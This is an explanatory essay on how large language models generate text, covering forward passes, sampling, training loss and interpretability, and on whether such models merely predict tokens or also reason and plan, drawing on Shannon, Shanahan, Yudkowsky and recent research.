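# Whether language models predict, extrapolate or plan when they produce the next token

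## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. To write a reply, a program picks one of the candidates, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. People disagree about what to call this process. Many say that the model predicts, or "just" predicts. Some prefer to say that it extrapolates, meaning that it extends a pattern beyond the data it learned from. Others hold that it sometimes works towards a word it will write only later, which would be a kind of planning. Much of the disagreement arises because people are describing different parts of the same system.

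### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as its running example. Each of its five words counts here as one token.

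The network first looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and about a hundred in large ones. At every layer, the network holds one vector for each token position, called the hidden state at that layer and position. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. The vector at the position of "for" starts out the same in any phrase, and by the last layer it contains the information the network has gathered from the phrase so far.

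Part of each layer, the feed-forward network, works on every position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. The transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, in the draft by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), illustrates it with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At this point "it" could refer to the chicken or to the road, so a useful hidden state for "it" should draw on both. Attention does this with a weighted sum. What it adds at position i is, up to a final rescaling,

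αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

where each v is a vector that the network computes from the hidden state at one position, and the weights α are positive and sum to 1. To get the weights, the network computes a "query" vector at position i and a "key" vector at every position up to i, and scores each pair by how well the two line up. In the example, "chicken" and "road" get large weights. A layer runs several of these sums side by side, each with its own learned queries and keys.

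The sum stops at position i, so a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. Aboulalaâ notes that without this restriction, the network would "predict" a token using that token as input.

After the last layer, the network compares the final hidden state above "for" with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. One run of the network from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. It yields a distribution at every position it processes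 (what follows "So", what follows "So long", and so on), but only the last one matters for writing new text.

### Choosing a token and running again

The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step with its own rules then picks one. For this reason, Aboulalaâ warns against the phrase "predict the next best word".

A program could always take the most probable token, which goes by the name of greedy decoding. The resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw by dividing every logit by a chosen number before the softmax. The figures from Jurafsky and Martin show the effect:

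| Candidate | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Most systems also discard improbable tokens before they draw the next one. Aboulalaâ explains that if the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. The randomness comes from the draw, since the network computes the same logits when given the same text and weights.

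If the draw gives "all", the program appends it, making the text six tokens long, and another forward pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This continues until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. Since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the hidden states at the first five positions are the same on the second pass as on the first, and in practice programs store what attention needs from them. At the sixth position, the network can therefore use what it computed at the earlier positions as well as the six tokens themselves.

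### The probability of a whole text

Next-token distributions also fix the probability of any complete text, through the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". After "So long and thanks for", the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens by Aboulalaâ's count, too many for anyone to list their probabilities. The factored form makes the distribution manageable.

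The chain rule is an identity, so it holds for every probability distribution over texts, whatever produced them. Even if a novelist settles the last line of a book before writing the first, the probabilities of the novelist's sentences still factor word by word, from left to right. Drawing one token at a time from a model's next-token distributions also gives an exact sample from its distribution over whole texts. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, is not guaranteed to produce the most likely text. The fact that a system emits one token at a time does not show whether it is short-sighted, although people commonly assume that such a system must be.

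### Training

The probabilities come from the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. In pretraining, developers run the network on existing text, often trillions of words of it, and score each next-token distribution by the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The score at one position is −log p(true next token). If the text continues with "all", to which the model gave 0.44, the penalty is 0.82 (with natural logarithms). Had the text continued with "that", at 0.08, the penalty would have been 2.53. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average over all positions:

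loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

An optimisation procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average next-token loss, then repeats with more text. By the chain rule, the log-probabilities of each token given the tokens before it add up to the log-probability of the whole text, so lowering the next-token loss is equivalent to raising the probability of the complete documents.

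Throughout pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even when its earlier predictions were wrong. If it put most of its probability on "the" where the document has "all", its next prediction still starts from "So long and thanks for all". This is called teacher forcing. Its large practical benefit is that one forward pass can score every position at once, because the complete document exists in advance. This isn't possible during generation, when the model works from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, which it never does under teacher forcing.

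Next-token training of transformers has changed little, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across most major models. In some variants, the network also learns to predict tokens further ahead, as in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, still using the next-token loss. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward.

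### How researchers look inside

Anyone with a model's weights can reproduce every step of a forward pass without knowing what a given hidden state represents. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys the tools for interpreting hidden states, and the experiments on planning rely on four of them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's hidden states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A high score means that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

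Researchers use sparse features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary that is typically 16 to 128 times the size of the hidden state. Many entries match something a person can name, such as food. The rewriting is imperfect, and Zhang and colleagues caution that small errors can accumulate until the copy no longer behaves like the original. Sparse autoencoders may also be less necessary than they seemed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of the feed-forward layers give equally sparse descriptions.

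An intervention is a change made to a hidden state during a run to see how it affects the output. In activation patching, researchers make this change by copying in a hidden state from another run. In a well-known experiment, researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the words "Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original hidden states one at a time. If restoring a state brought back the answer "Seattle", that state carried the relevant information.

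Researchers also intervene by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to change the output in a chosen way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one way to obtain the vector, which is to subtract the network's internal state on negative text from its state on positive text. If adding this vector makes the output more cheerful, then it has a causal effect on the tone, whereas a probe could only have shown a correlation.

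Newer methods train a model to describe hidden states in ordinary sentences, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) calls a burgeoning direction. Each description is a hypothesis about the hidden state and still needs support from an intervention.

### Four things a description may be about

"The model predicts" and "the model plans" look like claims about one object. Either may be about any of these:

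- the training objective, meaning the loss or reward that training optimises;
- the output of one forward pass, which is a next-token distribution;
- the computation inside that pass, from the first hidden states to the logits;
- the behaviour over a whole text, after hundreds or thousands of passes.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use a related scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They observe that the training objective is well understood because people wrote it. The model's behaviour and mechanisms are much more obscure, and a fact about the objective does not necessarily apply to them.

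In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". "It predicts Austin" is true as a description of the output, because the forward pass produced a probability distribution over the next token and "Austin" was selected from it.

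The network might have stored a similar sentence from its training text, with Dallas and Austin close together, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Both routes could give exactly the same probabilities, so the team traced sparse features through the network to find out which one it used. They found a group of features that stood for Texas. When they suppressed that group and switched on the features for California, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later found small sets of ordinary neurons that handle the step from city to state, and could change the answer by steering them.

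The tracing method works on a simplified stand-in for the network, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swap from Texas to California is stronger evidence because they made it in the original model. But they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the Texas step explains only part of the answer.

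## What makes an output a prediction

Most people would say that Claude 3.5 Haiku "predicted" the word "Austin" after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The verb has three easily confused meanings here, and what would make the model wrong depends on which one is meant.

To a statistician, predicting can mean estimating a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8. This is a good estimate if about 80% of the texts that begin this way continue with "Austin" and a poor one if only half do, so it can't be checked against a single text.

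In everyday speech, a prediction is a forecast, a claim about something that has a true answer. If someone covers the last word of a sentence in an existing document, and that word names the capital of Texas, the correct forecast is the word the writer used. That is "Austin" if the writer put "Austin", but "Houston" if the writer got the capital wrong and put that instead.

People also use "predict" for generating text, as when a chatbot writes a reply. There is no original reply to compare it with, so a reader can object that it is false or useless, but not that the model predicted the wrong words.

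### When the true next token exists

Pretraining supplies a covered word at every position. Imagine two models that process a document as far as "She took an umbrella because it was", where the next token is "raining". One gives "raining" a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3. Under the pretraining loss, their penalties are

−log 0.7 = 0.36 and −log 0.3 = 1.20

The model that gave "raining" a probability of 0.7 made the better forecast of this token. Its estimate could still be the worse of the two if only three in ten such sentences continue with "raining" and this happened to be one of them.

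It takes many documents to show which model's probabilities are more accurate. Suppose that 70 of every 100 such sentences continue with "raining" and 30 with "pouring", and that each model divides all its probability between these two words. The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61 for the 0.7 model, and 0.95 for the 0.3 model. A model that put 0.99 on "raining" would rank the correct word first as often as the 0.7 model, but its average penalty would be 1.39, because its penalty for each "pouring" would be 4.61. The average penalty is lowest when a model's probability equals the actual frequency. Pretraining therefore scores forecasts of single tokens, and over many tokens, accurate estimates score best.

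### The case for calling it prediction

Claude Shannon gave people the same task in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and revealed the right character after each guess. The person got 89 of 129 right, with most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the person kept guessing each character until correct, which took one guess for 79 of 102 characters and more than five guesses for only eight.

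Shannon used these scores to bound the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits needed per character under the most efficient code. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would need about 4.75 digits. Shannon put the figure between 0.6 and 1.3 for readers who had about a hundred characters of context. The calculation relied on an ideal predictor, which Shannon defined as one that guesses characters in order of their conditional probability, so "prediction" already had a statistical meaning.

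A prediction, in the sense used in Shannon's experiment, needs an answer that the guesser can't see, but the answer doesn't have to come later in time. The passages were already in print when people guessed their characters. Shannon even had someone guess backwards, naming the character before the known text. That person got 66 of 101 right on the first guess, against 70 when guessing forwards.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had four language models play Shannon's game. A model gives a probability for every token, so they could measure its score directly, whereas Shannon had to infer people's scores from the order of their guesses. With a hundred characters of context, the models' scores fell within Shannon's bounds, and they kept improving slowly up to about 10,000 characters. The researchers describe performance at this game as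 "essentially the objective function for training large language models".

Machine learning defines prediction in the statistical sense. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines the problem as learning a model that takes any opening stretch of text and outputs the conditional distribution of the next token. Under that definition, every forward pass outputs a prediction, whatever the program does with it afterwards.

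There is also evidence that predicting text and writing it are different skills. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, 60 participants read passages from the web and guessed the most likely next token at each step, making 18,530 guesses in all. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million weights beat every participant. The seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't help much. Some of the gap may come from tokens that are odd fragments, because it shrank considerably when the team kept only whole words.

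Naming one token doesn't test the whole distribution, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means that the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it faced 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the researchers showed 54 participants a passage with two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one from the small model GPT-2. Participants chose one of eleven confidence levels, from 1% to 99%, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the probability that people would give the true token. People again did worse than GPT-2 small. This result is less certain than the accuracy result because some participants found the scoring hard to follow and the method gives bad scores to anyone who is poor at stating probabilities.

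The same people could write more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a good predictor has to account for all the plausible ones.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used this difference to argue that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. In one example, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97, multiplied them and wrote "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it, which is much harder than multiplying and becomes impractical for large enough primes. Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper, it would have to work out how the experiment went, whereas the scientists only had to report what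 happened. A predictor can even be wrong about whether a nonsense word like "mongo" comes next, although the person making up the word can't get it wrong.

Yudkowsky argues against the assumption that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. His argument refutes the simplest version of that assumption, because the loss keeps falling as a model improves, with no stopping point at human ability. The essay also describes the training task as harder than "being an actual human", and commenters disagreed about what this means. Yudkowsky accepted the reading that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly. One commenter pointed out that this is true of practically any task, including chess.

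Another reader objected that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open whether the finished system is "just a predictor". The examples also depend on a next word that someone else has already written. A model writing a new list of products can use any primes, just as the original author could, although it would have to choose them before writing their product.

### When the model writes

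*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separately defines teacher forcing and autoregressive inference, which are both called "next-token prediction". When a model produces new text by autoregressive inference, there is no true next token to serve as a target.

The main objection to describing generation as prediction is that there is no true next token to compare the output with. If a model samples "that" after "So long and thanks for", with probability 0.08, there is no document in which to check the choice. A program can still compute −log 0.08, but the result measures how unusual the draw was rather than penalizing an error. Reinforcement learning removes the true next token from training as well.

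Researchers can still compare generated text with real text in bulk. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* measures the distance between the true distribution over whole sequences and the distribution the model produces when it runs on its own output. Such a comparison can show that a model writes "that" too often, but it can't identify any particular "that" as the mistake.

Generation also changes the evidence, because the program appends each sampled token to the text and the next forward pass treats it like any other part. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a puzzle to show how this can go wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which don't show what the expert was told. Each box holds the prize in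 half of the records.

As long as the model only watches, its probabilities are correct. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and after the expert opens box 1 it becomes certain that the prize is there. Now let the model choose. It still gives each box 1/2, so the program in effect tosses a coin, and the coin picks box 1. In the records, whoever opened box 1 found the prize, so the model again becomes certain of a prize. The true probability is still 1/2, because a coin toss carries no information about the boxes. In symbols:

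P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1 opened)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action the system set itself, which breaks the link between the choice and the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. In their example, an imagined fast-food chatbot writes "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" because the sentence is plausible, then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu. The problem disappears if the text already reveals where the prize is, because the choice then adds no information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that retraining on the correct distribution can also remove the error, with little extra training once the model has learned the general structure of the task.

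Experiments on language models have found a related effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns of a long task and found that models made more errors at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers in the context can lead models away from answers they had been confident about. It also compared each model's accuracy on a problem with and without two wrong answers in the context. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

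When a model becomes less accurate after its own errors, whether it is predicting badly depends on what "prediction" means. A document with ten mistakes probably contains an eleventh, so the model may be correctly estimating how such a document would continue, even though this leaves a user who wanted the right answer worse off.

### Three probabilities for one coin

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers often confuse three probability distributions when they interpret a model's output. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and a model has to fill in the last word of a sentence about a toss.

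The ideal probability of "heads" differs under three standards, so a model that is perfect by one is wrong by the other two. If the model is continuing ordinary text, the ideal is the share of such texts that have "heads" at that point. This could be well above 0.6, because people don't report coin tosses in proportion to how they fall. If the text asks for a guess and the aim is to be right as often as possible, the ideal is 1, because the best policy is to always answer "heads". If the user wants to know the coin's chance of landing heads, the ideal is 0.6.

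The same thing happens with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should spread its probability over everything that writers put there. Asked for the most likely next word, it should give nearly all its probability to one answer, such as "are". Wagner and Abend criticise earlier work that treated a difference between these two results as a defect in the model. They also criticise studies that find chatbots overconfident because the probability a model gives an answer exceeds the chance that the answer is correct. If the model's job is to give its best answer, the two numbers need not match.

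Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model write the probability down, as in "there is a 60% chance of heads". This is a forecast in the everyday sense, and tosses of the coin can show it to be wrong. They concede that the probabilities models state are often inaccurate, though less so than those derived from token probabilities.

Better training on text wouldn't by itself make a language model right about the situation a text describes. Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, uses a small mathematical model to show that even a perfect estimator of how text continues can be overconfident when the opening fits the wrong situation. For example, a medical case might read like routine ones until the line that reveals a rare disease. The estimator would correctly assign a high probability to a routine ending based on that opening, even though the patient has the rare disease.

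### Forecasters and novelists

Defenders of the word have a good reply to the missing-target objection, which is that a conditional probability can be well defined even if nobody will ever observe an outcome. Aboulalaâ defines the true distribution as that of a passage drawn at random from all the text produced in the language. On this definition, the probability of "all" after "So long and thanks for" is a fact about existing text, and it stays the same when a chatbot happens to be writing something new. (A prompt that resembles no existing text raises the separate problem of extrapolation.)

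A conditional forecast can be good or bad even if its condition is never met. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that if the wind turns west overnight, the chance of rain on Tuesday is 70%. The wind doesn't turn, so there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. People can still test the 70% against other nights when the wind did turn west. If rain followed on only 30% of them, it was a bad estimate. Similarly, a next-token distribution produced during generation has no outcome to compare it with, but researchers can test the model on existing documents to find out how good its estimates are.

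After assigning probabilities, a language model samples a token and appends it to the text, which a weather forecaster does not do. Suppose a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday rolls a ten-sided die, announces "rain" because it shows seven or less, and then bases Wednesday's forecast on a wet Tuesday. The 70% is still a prediction, but no one would call the announcement one. Sampling a token and appending it is much more like the announcement.

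A novelist who finishes a dead author's book is a harder case, because the novelist might have either of two aims. The novelist might be trying to work out the ending the author intended, in which case a lost final chapter, if found, could show that the novelist got it wrong. But if the aim is to write a good ending in the author's style, the lost chapter would show only that the author chose differently.

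It is also less clear what the probabilities refer to, because the conditional distribution is well defined only after someone has chosen which texts to compare with. The probability that the detective dies, for example, depends on whether the comparison is with the author's other books or with all detective stories. Aboulalaâ's definition counts all text in the language, but a reader who wants this book finished cares much more about this author's writing.

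The novelist does escape the problem of the two boxes. Ortega and colleagues note that if opening a box determined where the prize was, the choice would be evidence about the prize. Similarly, once the novelist has written that the butler is holding the knife, it is true in the story, and the next page should take it into account. Wagner and Abend likewise treat story generation as a case in which there is no world of interest beyond the words. The fast-food chatbot is different because what it writes doesn't change what is on the menu.

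The test of the lost chapter gives different results for the same language model, depending on whether the text it is asked to produce already exists. If a researcher feeds the model the first half of a published article, the researcher can compare its forecasts with the actual second half and find them wrong. If a user asks the model for a new poem, it runs the same kind of forward pass and outputs the same kind of distribution, but there is no existing poem to compare with the result.

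## Whether training on prediction makes a model only a predictor

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, defines a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token. This describes the output of a forward pass well. People who say a model "just" predicts the next token usually want to rule out planning, reasoning or knowledge of the world, based on how developers trained the model and without looking inside it.

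Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. A system does only what its developers trained it to do.
3. A system that only predicts tokens does not plan, reason or model the world.

If all three premises are true, the model does not plan, reason or model the world. People seldom state the premise that a system does only what its developers trained it to do, but without it, the conclusion about the finished model doesn't follow from the training objective.

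### Shanahan's "engineering fact"

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reject the argument and name the AI researcher Murray Shanahan as someone who set it out explicitly. Shanahan's own writing is more careful than that suggests.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asks whether a model that solves reasoning problems missing from its training text must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction. He replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", and finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve such problems, even if unreliably. He thinks the model draws on an enormously complex learned distribution over human writing rather than pasting together fragments of its training text. Under that distribution, the most likely continuation of a well-phrased problem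 is an attempt to solve it, and the attempt is sometimes correct because people have published so many problems with their answers.

One of Shanahan's examples is a prompt with the lines "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by "crick, crack ->". The most likely continuation is "cruck". A model can produce this even if nobody has written that line before, because human writing is full of lists whose items share a pattern, and a large enough model can plausibly learn a fairly general way to complete them. Shanahan thinks worked examples of reasoning in a prompt affect the output in the same way. Completing a pattern doesn't guarantee valid logic, so he would fully trust a language model's arguments only if someone reverse engineered the model and found a mechanism that followed the logic.

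Most of the paper is about words such as "know" and "believe". A model adds "Neil Armstrong" to "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and "the Shire" to a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned. The first answer depends on a fact about the world and the second on a novel, but the network computes which words are likely to follow in both cases. Shanahan considers whether training has produced internal mechanisms that deserve names like "knowledge". He answers that a bare language model can't check its words against anything outside the text, so "belief" in the full sense doesn't apply, whatever its mechanisms are.

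That is a reason to be careful with the word "belief". It is a much weaker reason to deny that language models reason, as Shanahan points out, since a valid inference is valid whatever its subject. It seems an even weaker reason to deny that they plan, because settling on a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it doesn't require contact with the world outside the text.

Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan still accepted that language models predict tokens but rejected the reductionist reading of his paper, that they do nothing more. He wished he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it, because the original wording seemed to rule out calling the models intelligent. He thinks the word "belief" fits better as systems gain ways to find things out. A simple chatbot can't check whether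 a pot is full of water, but a robot with a language model inside it might be able to.

### What developers train a model to do

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token. Nearly every model that the public uses has also gone through later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Shanahan thinks the later training changes little. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or with a crude insult. After training on human raters' judgements, it might continue with "a well-known politician". In his description, the model is still being asked which words are likely to follow, but only from among those that raters would approve of.

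Shanahan then imagines the reverse case. A vast number of raters reward random strings of tokens whenever something meaningful turns up, and after an immense time they end up with a model much like one pretrained on text. He concludes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was made. If prediction and reward could both lead to much the same model, the training objective alone can't settle what the model does.

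Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think that later training changes what the model is. They compare it to household products, where a new use changes what the product is only if it guides the product's development. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it into a toy. WD-40 is a spray designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it to loosen rusty bolts, but the company seems never to have reformulated the basic product for that purpose, so on their account it is still "just a water displacer".

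They apply the same test to language models. A forward pass consists of arithmetic, but people don't usually call a model just a number cruncher, because developers adjusted its weights until it predicted tokens well. Developers then adjusted the weights again until the model answered questions to people's satisfaction. If the first round of training makes the model a next-token predictor, the second makes it a question answerer as well.

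This argument works for chatbots, but it implies that a base model is still only a predictor. It also concerns what a thing is for, which differs from what it can do. WD-40 loosens rusty bolts whatever its function is. If the philosophers are right that its only function is to displace water, then a thing can do more than its makers designed it to do, which casts doubt on the second premise even for a base model.

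### From the objective to the computation

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the second premise in an Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone working on a sum is thinking about neither, and a monk can choose to be celibate.

Alexander also compares how people and models learn. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict it better. A child might then learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still ends up adding. In Alexander's view, people who say "just a next-token predictor" confuse levels of optimisation by mistaking the process that shaped a system for a description of what the system does.

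He admits that the evolutionary comparison is slightly off, because evolution is more like the AI company and predictive coding is more like next-token training. Predictive coding is also a theory that may turn out to be wrong or incomplete. The example of the monk doesn't depend on that theory. It shows that how something works can differ from the objective that produced it, but not that this has happened in a language model.

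For that, Alexander turns to an experiment in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. The model receives tokens and no picture of the page, so it has to work out from the tokens how full the line is.

The researchers found that the network adds up the lengths of the tokens to count the characters so far. It represents this count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Different sparse features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention then "twists" the curve to estimate the distance to the edge of the line. The network arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a straight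 boundary separates the cases where the line should break from those where it shouldn't. Interventions on the hidden states supported this account. The researchers also found "visual illusions", which are character sequences that disrupt the count.

Alexander offers a rough explanation of why the model represents the character count as a curve. With a separate dimension for every possible count, a line of 100 characters would take up 100 dimensions. A single number that grows with the count would need only one, but the network can't handle such fine differences in one value. Six dimensions turned out to be a workable compromise.

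The loss function contains nothing about character counts or curves, and the network learned to count because counting improves its predictions. This is one narrow skill in one model, and keeping track of the end of a line isn't planning in any interesting sense. But it clearly shows that "it predicts the next token" can be true of the output while leaving out nearly everything about the computation.

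A defender could answer that training did teach the model to count, since counting lowers the loss. That seems right to me, but then "what its developers trained it to do" covers anything that helps with prediction, including representing a later word if that helps.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that "next-token prediction on broad data" is a very general description of many tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting the last word of a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. A model may fail to learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, but the objective doesn't prevent it from learning them.

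### Whether a predictor can also plan or reason

The third premise is that a system that only predicts tokens doesn't plan, reason or model the world. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the usual defense of this premise the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in simpler terms, such as statistical calculations or next-token predictions, and concludes that it can't have some more impressive capacity. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

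The inference is valid if the critic adds evidence that a system of that kind can't have the capacity. For example, the way a piano's hammers and strings work explains why it can't play a note between two adjacent keys. Millière and Buckner doubt that facts about the architecture, the objective or the amount of training data will usually provide such evidence, and look instead to experiments on what trained models do and how they do it.

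A critic might make the weaker claim that prediction explains the behaviour, so there is no need to bring in reasoning as well. *Deflating Deflationism* sets two conditions for this argument. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and the one without reasoning must be better. Explanations do compete in some cases. For example, training text is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model produces such descriptions whether or not it has any experiences. It is harder to see why prediction and logical reasoning would compete. Most people accept explanations of a person's behaviour in terms of both neurons and thoughts, so someone who thinks prediction excludes reasoning in a model has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people.

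Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first can answer a question about who pitched well in the 1970s but not one about how to whisk an egg.

They compare this with the "gene's-eye view" in biology, on which natural selection acts only on genes. That view has trouble explaining stretches of DNA that spread by copying themselves even when this disrupts the surrounding genome. To explain them, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on single genes. The philosophers think that sentences and paragraphs likewise have a structure that one misses by looking only at how a model adds each token. They describe language models as next-token predictors that also map networks of associations between tokens.

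The baseball example is a weaker objection than it looks, because a defender can explain the difference by saying that one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking. The philosophers' evidence for the association networks is also weak. They point out that attention draws on many earlier tokens, but this shows only what information is available to the network. We would need an experiment like the one on line breaks to find out how the network uses that information.

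Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer a related challenge, that language models are "stochastic parrots". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued that models string words together without any grasp of meaning. This isn't quite the same as saying that they only predict tokens, since a predictor might be sensitive to meaning and a real parrot doesn't predict anything. Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies:

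- People also learn from statistical patterns, so the challenge threatens human understanding too.
- Representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Some grasp of physics helps with predicting the words of a physics textbook.
- Models have abilities that nobody trained them for specifically, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.
- Experiments have found structured representations inside models, including models of board games.

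The reply about new abilities is the weakest, because Shanahan's explanation of learning from examples involves only completing patterns. The point about physics shows only that representing the world would be useful, not that models do it, so the case depends largely on the experiments.

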